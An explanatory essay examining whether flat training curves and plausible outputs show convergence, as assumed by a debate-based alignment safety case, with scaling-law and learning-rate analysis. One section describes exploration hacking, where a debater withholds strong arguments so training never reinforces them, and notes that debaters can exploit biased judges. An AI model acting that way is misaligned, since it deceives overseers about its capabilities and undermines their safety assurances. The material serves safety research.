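# Flattening training curves and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence that an AI model's training has converged

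## The claim that training has converged, and what depends on it

In machine learning, training has converged when the model has settled into a state that more training no longer improves. Engineers mostly care about this because they want to avoid spending money on computing time that doesn't improve the model. Convergence is also a premise in arguments about safety. Some of these arguments start from a mathematical result about the end point of training, so they need evidence that an actual training run reached it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an argument of this sort in 2025. Their evidence for convergence is that further training brings less and less improvement and that the model's outputs look roughly reasonable.

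### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on its training task. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

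To lower the loss, the training program needs to know which way to move each weight. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An update step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. For example, a model with one weight, w, and a loss of w² has a gradient of 2w. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves w to 0.8 and cuts the loss from 1 to 0.64. The second cuts the loss to about 0.41. After twenty updates the loss is roughly 0.0001, and further steps make no visible difference. Real training is noisier because computing the gradient over all the data at each step would take too much computation. Instead, the program estimates the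 gradient from a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so the measured loss fluctuates even when its average has stopped changing.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, called rewards, rather than correct answers. The model does something, which for a language model means writing text, and a person or a program scores the result. Updates make highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so training raises the average reward, or return, whereas ordinary training lowers a loss. The model's policy is the rule by which its weights turn a situation into behaviour. Unlike ordinary training, reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour that the model has tried, which matters a great deal for convergence. If the model never produces a certain kind of answer, nothing in training reveals that the answer would have scored well. Trying varied behaviour is called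 exploration.

### Three meanings of "converged"

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. The update rule leaves the weights unchanged there, but the point isn't necessarily a good one. For example, the loss −w² has zero gradient at its maximum, w = 0, where any change to w would lower the loss.

A local optimum is a setting that no small change can improve, such as w = 0 when the loss is w². The usual test is that the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction. At a saddle point, the gradient is also zero, but the loss rises in one direction and falls in another. With a single weight, an example is w = 0 when the loss is w³, where the loss is higher to the right and lower to the left. This point passes the usual test because the curvature there is exactly zero, even though it is not a local optimum. Noise-free gradient descent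 that starts at w = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1 approaches 0 ever more slowly and never passes it, although the loss is lower just beyond.

A local optimum need not be the best one. The loss 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² + 32 has two local minima, one at w = −1 with a loss of 27 and one at w = 2 with a loss of 0. A run that starts at w = −2 and takes small steps settles at w = −1.

People use "converged" for at least three different states of affairs, and these examples pull them apart:

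- The measured loss has stopped changing. This is a fact about a curve, over some stretch of training and at some precision of measurement.
- The weights have reached a local optimum. This is a fact about the loss in the neighbourhood of the current weights.
- No further training of any kind would help, whether with other data, another learning rate, a different starting point or more exploration.

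The run that moves slowly along w³ and the run stuck at w = −1 both have flat curves, but only the second is at a local optimum. Even for that run, a different starting point would have taken the loss from 27 to 0. The same distinctions hold in reinforcement learning, with the return in place of the loss.

Each of these claims requires different evidence. A training curve directly shows whether the loss is still changing. Whether the weights are at a local optimum depends on the gradient and the curvature around them, which the curve does not show. The only way to learn whether other training would help is to try some or to have a theory that covers it. Failed attempts cannot fully settle the question, because there is always something else to try.

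### What the debate safety case needs from convergence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Companies in other hazardous industries write them, and several AI developers have committed to producing them or something similar. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than humans. The concern is that the agent might sabotage the research by returning false results. Because people could not reliably check its work unaided, the company would train it through debate.

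In debate training, two AI systems argue a question and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. The sketch uses a version called prover-estimator debate. The prover answers the question and breaks the case for its answer into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. This continues until the claims are small enough for a human, or a model that imitates human judges, to decide. A dispute over a large piece of software, for example, might come down to which version of a library it runs on. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The protocol is designed to address a weakness of earlier ones, in which a dishonest debater could succeed with an argument whose flaw neither side could locate with any feasible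 amount of computing. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can respond to such an argument by giving its subclaims low probabilities, without finding the flaw.

The argument for safety makes four claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game (C2.1), a state in which neither debater could gain more than a small amount by switching to any other policy, however different. The second is that in any such equilibrium, the system errs on at most a small fraction of questions (C2.2). The third is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε (C2.3). The fourth is that a system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm where the company uses it (C1.2). Buhl and colleagues specify that the equilibrium concerns whole policies, which fix how a debater plays in every debate, rather than the moves in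 a single round.

Every later step in the argument depends on C2.1, the claim that training has converged. The reason to expect honesty is a result about debaters at equilibrium, so it gives no assurance about a pair whose training stopped short of it. Halfway through training, a prover might gain from false claims because the estimator has not yet learned to doubt them. The later steps rest on the cautious assumption that every remaining error does as much damage as it could, and they compare the expected number of errors with the number that sabotage would take. As an illustration, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten bad ones, so the argument works only if sabotage would take many more than ten. Without C2.1, there is no basis for the error rate in this calculation. Convergence matters again in deployment, because the company would also train a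 "checker" model until convergence to assess each finished research paper.

C2.1 itself rests on three narrower claims:

- An efficient pair of models at an approximate global equilibrium exists (C3.1). The evidence would be a mathematical proof. "Efficient" means here that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computing than the prover.
- Training has converged to a local equilibrium (C3.2), a state in which neither debater can gain by a small change to its own policy.
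- That local equilibrium is also an approximate global one (C3.3).

Flattening improvement and reasonable outputs together form evidence item E4.2, which Buhl and colleagues offer only for C3.2. They write in two sentences that one can observe diminishing returns from additional training and check that the outputs look "at least roughly reasonable". They do not specify which quantity should flatten, for how long or to what precision. This omission matters in a game where the two players' payoffs always add up to zero.

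However, they place most of the difficulty of reaching the global equilibrium in C3.3, so it would be unfair to treat E4.2 as their case for it. They acknowledge that little evidence supports C3.3. One open question is whether training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. Their evidence that it could, which they call weak, is that efficient algorithms exist for much simpler games whose strategies fit in a table. Debate is not such a game, and turning what a model knows by rule of thumb into explicit arguments could take enormous trees of subclaims. Training might also get stuck in a local optimum, as the run at w = −1 did, and they have no good evidence against this.

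The sketch identifies exploration hacking as the main concern. This is when a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument and never use it. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems that cites the sketch, explains that a good objective does not protect against this, because a model that holds back may not end up with a policy that earns the maximum reward, even if all such policies are safe. The debater's return would still level off, but at a lower value, and small changes to its policy would not necessarily raise it. So C3.2 could be true while C3.3 is false. The sketch therefore calls for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, and says that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. It describes as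 "mostly a hunch" the claim that the other ways of failing matter less than exploration hacking.

In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, about two weeks before the sketch appeared, Pfau (2025) distinguished looking converged from being converged more openly than the sketch does. Pfau presented convergence as an assumption that the safety case needs, and described performance as something that "appears converged" on the loss curves. Pfau wanted a way to show that such performance also holds up when the weights are perturbed, as a reason to think that the model is not exploration hacking. There are proofs that SGD converges efficiently for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped like w² and have no inferior valleys to get stuck in, but Pfau pointed out that today's models are usually outside that setting.

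Convergence is also central to the research agenda that UK AISI's alignment team published in May 2025. The team wants "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process with enough data, time and network capacity will yield a system with some specified property. It sees these as a middle way between tests on current models, which it considers too weak, and full formal verification of a network, which it considers probably too hard. Such a proof applies to a real model only if the model's training got close enough to the limit the proof describes, so the team asks for "some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria".

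Even complete success on C2.1 would leave other ways to fail. A debater that plays the game perfectly will exploit a judge's weaknesses if doing so is rewarded. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire in this way when judges have systematic biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary of the event. More training against a flawed judge could well make this problem worse. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that a model can also do well on its training loss and act unsafely in a different setting. These problems belong to C2.2 and C2.3.

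### How the argument has developed since

When the sketch came out, the proof it needed for C3.1 was still unpublished. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) then supplied one. In an early version, the main theorem contained an error caused by the definition of a stable argument. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected text dates from July 2026.

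The corrected theorem makes it possible to say how close to equilibrium training has to get. Suppose debates run d levels deep, and an argument has stability ρ, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times x. Then the prover answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions (ε is here just a parameter of the theorem), provided that two things hold. Suitable arguments must exist for nearly all questions, and neither player may be able to gain more than α by deviating, where

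α < ε / ρ^(d+1).

The paper calculates ρ = 4 for a majority verdict over scientific studies when two thirds of them agree. With three levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem then guarantees more than 95% correct answers if α is below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. If the payoffs of single debates vary by 0.1 around their average, detecting a difference that small would require averaging over millions of debates, which is far more precision than a flat-looking curve on a plot provides.

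The proof shows that a capable estimator of moderate size exists, which is what C3.1 requires, but it leaves open whether SGD would find one when training debaters. It constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs access to the true answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't depend on flat training curves. If the prover has honest, stable arguments available, it can secure a known minimum payoff. Otherwise, a good estimator pushes its payoff below a known threshold. The level of the prover's payoff could therefore show whether training has succeeded, but only if the estimator is playing close to its best. A dishonest prover can also score well against a poorly trained estimator, so the check assumes that one of the two players has already converged. The paper ends by conceding that the full safety case has "a lot more holes to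 fill", and E4.2 has not changed since 2025.

E4.2 lacks a link between evidence and claim. The sketch's notation requires an argument to explain why each piece of evidence adequately supports its claim, and the two sentences on C3.2 skip that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique from the standpoint of established safety engineering, similarly faults some of the work on alignment safety cases for missing the core of the notation, which is justifying claims through evidence and argument. Combining two pieces of evidence adds a further difficulty. A later paper from UK AISI's alignment team, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that an overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every individual result is right, when the assessor misjudges how correlated the uncertainties in those results are. A debater that withholds its best arguments could produce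 both a flat curve and reasonable-looking answers.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten. For C3.3, the ratio for E4.2 is probably close to 1, because exploration hacking would produce much the same observations as a true global equilibrium. For C3.2, the ratio depends on how often curves flatten and outputs pass a quick reading even though small changes to the weights would still bring an improvement.

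## Why loss curves flatten long before the gains run out

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers have measured how the loss falls during this stage across hundreds of models. In practically every run, the curve flattens early, but the model still improves a good deal along the part that looks flat.

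### The power law

When a model of a given size trains on D tokens, its final loss is close to

L(D) = E + B/D^β

The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%. E is the floor, which the loss approaches as the amount of data D grows without limit. The second term, B/D^β, is the reducible loss, the part that more training of the same kind would eventually remove. B sets its size and β sets how quickly it shrinks. With β = 1, doubling the data would halve this term, but measured values of β are much smaller.

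The best-known constants come from DeepMind's 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla. The team trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses to a formula with one more term, for the number of weights N:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For a model of fixed size, A/N^α is a constant, so that model's floor is E + A/N^α. More data cannot lower it.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the constants published in the 2022 paper fit that paper's own results badly. The 2024 team recovered 240 data points from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitted the same formula.

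| Constant | 2022 original | 2024 re-fit (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The re-fitted curve has a higher floor and approaches it faster. Part of the original's poor fit came from rounding, since the 2022 paper printed β as 0.28. The rest came from the fitting program stopping before it had converged, because the team had averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it. Such programs stop when a step reduces the error by less than a preset amount, and averaging over 400 points makes every reduction 400 times smaller.

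The early stop also made the result look far more certain than it was. To measure the uncertainty, the team repeated the fit on resampled data, but each repeat stopped close to where it had started, so they all gave similar results. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs. The practical advice about how to balance model size and data still held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it.

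### How much is left when the curve looks flat

Write R(D) for the reducible loss, B/D^β. When a run had seen 90% of its data, the reducible loss was B/(0.9D)^β, which equals R(D) × 0.9^(−β). The last tenth of the run therefore improved the loss by

R(0.9D) − R(D) = R(D) × (0.9^(−0.3658) − 1) ≈ 0.0393 × R(D)

Since 1/0.0393 is about 25, the loss left to remove is about 25 times the improvement made in the last tenth. This ratio doesn't depend on D, so it is the same for short and long runs. Doubling the data multiplies R by 2^(−0.3658), or about 0.776, which removes only about 22% of it. Removing half takes 6.7 times the data. Progress is even slower with the original constants, where the loss left to remove is 33 times the last tenth's improvement and doubling the data removes 18% of it.

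The table applies the re-fit to a model with 70 billion weights, the same size as Chinchilla. The third row is for the amount of data Chinchilla trained on.

| Tokens | Loss | Improvement in the last tenth | Reducible loss left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion | 2.304 | 0.0159 | 0.405 |
| 140 billion | 2.073 | 0.0069 | 0.175 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.0030 | 0.075 |
| 14 trillion | 1.931 | 0.0013 | 0.032 |

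These figures are approximate for any single run, because the law describes the final losses of separate runs, each trained to its own planned length. Within one run, the learning-rate schedule also bends the loss curve.

On an ordinary plot, the third row looks finished. If the plot is 10 centimetres tall and its vertical axis goes from 1.5 to 5, the curve drops by about 0.6 millimetres across its entire right half. Plotting the same numbers differently removes the flattening. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

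log(L − floor) = log B − β log D

which is a straight line with slope −β. Every tenfold increase in data lowers the line by the same distance. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the power law as a straight line on logarithmic axes, but this works only after subtracting the floor. Otherwise, the line bends towards the horizontal there too.

For some processes, a flat curve does mean that almost nothing is left to gain. In the earlier example of gradient descent on w², each update multiplies the loss by 0.64. After twenty updates, the remaining loss is only about 0.7 times what the last two updates removed, and after two hundred it is about 0.0001 times what the last twenty removed. Whether a flat curve means that training is finished therefore depends on the curve's shape, and the shape of pretraining curves does not support that conclusion.

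If the loss follows a power law, a run will eventually meet any fixed threshold for stopping, such as an improvement of less than 0.001 over the last tenth of the run. This is because the last tenth's improvement is a fixed share of the remaining gain, which shrinks towards zero. The 70-billion-weight model would meet this threshold after about 27 trillion tokens, with 0.025 still to gain. Meeting a threshold ten times stricter would take about 540 times as much data, and the remaining gain would again be 25 times the threshold. A rule based on improvement per billion tokens is even weaker in a long run, because a billion tokens is a tiny share of the whole.

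A threshold is still useful if someone has established the law for that particular run, because researchers can then use it to quantify the remaining loss. The debate safety case cites no such law. Debate training would need its own measurements because it uses reinforcement learning, where researchers often fit rewards with S-shaped curves instead.

### Estimating the floor

Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses they have measured and finding the value the curve approaches. Besiroglu and colleagues started their fit from a grid of initial values, to avoid ending in a poor local optimum, and measured the uncertainty by refitting to 4,000 random resamples of their 240 points. The standard error of the floor, E, was 0.03. The Chinchilla-sized model in the table had only 0.075 of reducible loss left, so an error of two standard errors,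 or 0.06, would be most of it. The 2022 constants imply that 0.142 was left, nearly twice as much.

They also had many runs of different sizes and lengths. Someone who watches a single run sees one stretch of one curve, and quite different floors can fit it. For the 70-billion-weight model, the re-fit puts the floor at 1.899. A second curve, with β = 0.2849 and a floor of 1.867, matches the re-fit at 140 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens and never differs from it by more than 0.0023 in between. Yet at 1.4 trillion tokens the second curve leaves 0.107 to gain, over 40% more than the re-fit does. Averaging over enough data could detect a gap of 0.0023, but this would identify the right floor only if real training followed the formula at least that closely.

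*Skaling* (2026) used a large set of training runs to test how well the formula extrapolates. The formula explained 99.5% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside (2.46 against 0.77). A close fit to the visible part of a curve is therefore weak evidence about where the curve ends, though it is much better than judging by eye.

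### Undertrained models, then and now

Developers have stopped training too early before. In 2019, the RoBERTa team at Facebook found that BERT, a widely used language model from Google, was significantly undertrained. They trained a very similar network for longer and on more text, and it did much better. In 2022, the Chinchilla team found that the large models of the day were undertrained in a different sense, with too many weights and too little training text for the computing they used. Chinchilla, which was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and had used about the same amount of computing.

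The figure of 20 tokens per weight is a rule for allocating a fixed training budget, and a model that follows it still has a loss well above its floor. Developers now train far past that point because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount, though they mention the figure only in passing and give no source. That would be roughly 2,000 tokens per weight. If the law holds that far out, the extra data removes about 81% of the reducible loss left at 20 tokens per weight.

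### Whether the remaining gains matter

One could accept all of this and still reply that an improvement of a few hundredths is too small to care about. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains can be worth a lot on long tasks. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability p^t, and the length it can complete with even odds is

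t = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with independent probability p, and a single wrong step fails the task. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is about 69 steps when p is 99% and about 138 when p is 99.5%. For small error rates, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length, even when accuracy is already so high that the improvement barely shows on a chart.

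Sinha and colleagues then tested how far real models get on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. All but the two smallest were near-perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would show little difference between them. But the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish.

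The simple formula overestimated these models' performance. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, because accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on. The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of this drop. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into the record of previous turns, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected.

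The researchers also measured how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The first two figures correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% under the constant-accuracy formula, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in the number of additions.

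This experiment measures the accuracy of finished models on an artificial task, so it doesn't show how much longer a task a model could complete after a given drop in pretraining loss. But the same arithmetic applies to the error count in the debate safety case. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.95% would cut the ten bad actions in the earlier example to about five. If sabotage takes eight bad actions, the safety argument would work at 99.95% accuracy but not at 99.9%.

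### Flattening from one model to the next

The power law describes training under one recipe, with the algorithm, data and other settings held fixed. A different kind of curve plots the final losses of successive models, each trained with its own recipe. This kind can flatten too, and OpenAI's did. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the same average of −ln p as above. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training, so the values are not comparable with Chinchilla's. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

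Most of the fall in pretraining loss since 2022 came at the end of the period. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone looking at those models at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was close to its limit, but within a year the loss was far lower.

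The exact shape is somewhat uncertain because, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4, and the set of test code is small. The cause of the break is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch reflected what OpenAI had tried and was not evidence of a floor.

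The OpenAI record is evidence against inferring from a plateau that no further training of any kind would help. It doesn't show whether any one of these runs had reached a local optimum, because a successor with other data or a larger network could do better either way. The evidence against inferring a local optimum is the power law within a recipe, under which more training would still lower the loss after a run of any finite length.

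Experiments with training recipes support the same conclusion. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model reads a fixed dataset repeatedly under earlier recipes, the loss eventually gets worse as computing grows. The loss kept falling with larger models, a much stronger penalty on large weights and the combined predictions of several models.

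Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

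## How the learning rate shapes the curve

Within a single run, the learning rate can make the loss curve flatten before the model has converged. A high rate can keep the measured loss from falling while the model is still improving, and a rate close to zero can stop the model from changing.

### The noise floor

In the earlier example, gradient descent on w² brought the loss almost to zero because every gradient was exact. With SGD, each update contains some random error.

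Suppose that the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature (for w², h = 2). Each measured gradient is the true one, hw, plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². With learning rate η, an update gives

new w = (1 − ηh)w − η × error

The first term pulls w towards the minimum at 0, and the second knocks it away again. Write V for the average of w². Since the error doesn't depend on w,

new V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²

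The pull and the knocks balance when new V equals V. Provided that ηh is below 2, this happens at V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). Multiplying by h/2 gives the average loss above the minimum:

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)) ≈ ησ²/4 when ηh is small

For the loss w² with gradient noise of variance σ² = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss settles at about 0.028, and more updates at that rate won't lower it. Cutting the rate to 0.01 lowers it to about 0.0025 within roughly a hundred updates. The weight was already fluctuating around the minimum, so the plateau came entirely from the step size.

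Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, derive the same floor and point out that a higher learning rate reaches its floor sooner, but the floor is higher. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and therefore halves the floor.

The formula from the one-weight quadratic also approximates the loss curves of some neural networks. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained language-model-style networks of about 10 to 80 million weights to predict small images piece by piece. They took the loss curve from a run with a fixed learning rate and added a correction equal to a constant times the change in learning rate times the measured gradient noise. With the constant set to 0.21, compared with 0.25 in the quadratic model, the result closely matched the curves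 for other schedules, model sizes and run lengths.

### A valley with a sloping floor

With more than one weight, noise in some directions can hide progress in others. Add to w² a second weight, y, along which the loss falls gently forever:

loss = w² − 0.01y

This surface is a straight valley with steep sides in w and a floor that slopes down in y. It has no minimum, so no run can reach a local optimum. Suppose the gradient noise has variance 1 and affects only w.

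| Learning rate | Average height above the valley floor | Descent along the floor per 1,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |

At the higher rate, the loss fluctuates by about 0.04 around its average, so a descent of 0.01 over a thousand updates is hard to see. Cutting the rate tenfold lowers the loss by 0.025 almost at once, as much as 2,500 updates along the valley floor at the higher rate. The curve then becomes flatter than before, because the steps along the valley are ten times shorter.

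In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the pretraining loss of language models has roughly this shape, which they call a river valley. They wanted to explain the odd loss curves produced by the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, in which the learning rate rises during a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end. The loss stays high and improves slowly during the constant phase, then drops sharply during the decay, often ending lower than under a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually throughout.

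In their account, a high rate makes the weights bounce between the valley's sides while still carrying them quickly downstream, and the decay lets them settle towards the river. They prove this for an idealised case with a straight river and no noise along it. The expected loss is then the loss at a point on the river plus a "hill" term proportional to η, and the distance travelled downstream is roughly proportional to the sum of all the learning rates so far. (Their hill term is ησ²/2 per steep direction, twice the value derived above.)

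To test the picture on a real model, they trained a GPT-2 network with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and saved it at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. They then measured the loss at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, as one would expect if the two checkpoints sat on opposite slopes of a valley. When they instead decayed the rate over those last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. Both results fit the account, though two lines through a space with 124 million dimensions can't establish the shape of the whole surface.

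Their larger experiments used models of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion weights. They trained each model in a single run, decaying the learning rate just before 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens and raising it abruptly after the first two decays. They compared the results with a separate run for each token budget that used a tuned gradual schedule. The validation losses (measured on text kept out of training) never differed by more than 0.006. So although the curve was flat at the decayed end of the 50-billion-token stage, the models could still improve once the rate went back up.

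The sharp drop in loss during decay reflects larger improvements on some kinds of text than on others. Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep directions correspond to text whose continuation is uncertain, and the river to predictable facts. They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on invented cities, some where nearly all residents had the same name and others with a wide mix of names. Compared with a constant rate, decaying the rate helped on the mixed cities but ended with a slightly higher loss on the predictable ones.

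### Curves that flatten on schedule

Many runs use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to zero or to a small fraction of the peak. When 10% of the run is left, a cosine schedule that ends at zero has lowered the rate to about 2.4% of its peak. Leaving out warmup, the last tenth of the run contributes 0.16% of the sum of the learning rates, compared with 10% at a constant rate, 1% for a linear decay to zero, and about 2% for a cosine that ends at a tenth of the peak. If progress along the valley depends on the sum of the rates, it nearly stops by the planned end of the run, even if the valley continues much further.

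The curve also depends on the noise. Under a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate and its slope both approach zero, so the curve levels off. Under a linear decay to zero, the noise floor keeps falling until the last update, and the loss can keep falling with it. Any further updates would have size zero, so the curve would be flat, as it would be even for an untrained network at a learning rate of zero.

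The planned length of a run therefore affects what its curve looks like at any given step. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares runs of a model with half a billion weights at step 2,000. In runs scheduled for 2,000 steps, the learning rate had already decayed to 1% of its peak. In runs left at the software's default length of a trillion tokens, or over 20 million steps, the rate was still warming up and had reached 10% of its peak. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) uses a separate cosine run for each amount of data because a run reaches its final loss only at its end.

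Developers of large models generally set the end of the learning-rate schedule by budget. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights and a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule planned over 20 trillion tokens, with the rate falling to 1% of its peak over the last 5 trillion. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers planned a cosine schedule of 5 trillion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model, then stretched it midway through the run to cover their whole dataset of 5.93 trillion. They planned the larger model's schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens and cut it off at 5.5 trillion. They also trained one model with reinforcement learning for about five days, released it, and then continued the same run for another 21 days to make its successor.

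Some runs also end with noise that a lower learning rate would remove. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports small-model experiments that changed only the final part of the schedule, for example by letting the rate fall further. This improved all 15 runs based on the Olmo 3 recipe, which normally ends at a tenth of the peak rate, but only one of eight runs based on the Marin recipe, which already decays to about zero.

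### Predicting the curve from the schedule

Researchers can now predict much of a pretraining curve from the learning rates alone, after fitting a few constants. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, use the formula

L(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^(−α) − reduction from decay

Here S(t) is the sum of the learning rates up to step t, and L₀, A and α are fitted constants. The last term adds up the effects of every learning rate cut so far, each of which takes a while to appear in full.

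The formula was fitted to three runs at each of three model sizes, from 25 to 400 million weights. It then predicted the loss curves for schedules it had not been fitted to, including WSD and runs three times as long. The average error was 0.004 to 0.005, while changing only the random seed shifted the loss by about 0.001. The predictions explained at least 99.7% of the variation. The formula also predicted the loss under a schedule that moved up and down at random. It was somewhat less accurate at higher peak rates, explaining 99.4% of the variation at twice the usual peak rate.

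The effect of the learning rate also depends on the size of the weights, so it can change during training even when the setting is constant. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the learning rate by the overall size of the weights and call the result the effective learning rate. They compared pairs of runs with very different learning rates and weight sizes but the same effective learning rate at every step. Across 26 comparisons, on models of up to a billion weights, the average gap between the two loss curves had a median of 0.0025 and was always below 0.005. Changing the random seed made a difference of more than 0.01. The match was looser for networks without certain normalisation layers.

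This matters for plateaus because weights tend to grow during training unless something limits them. As they grow, the effective rate falls and progress slows, even if the nominal rate stays the same. Liu and colleagues also show the opposite case, in which weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each update, keeps the effective rate high. The loss is then higher at first and lower at the end, because noise masks the gains until late in the run.

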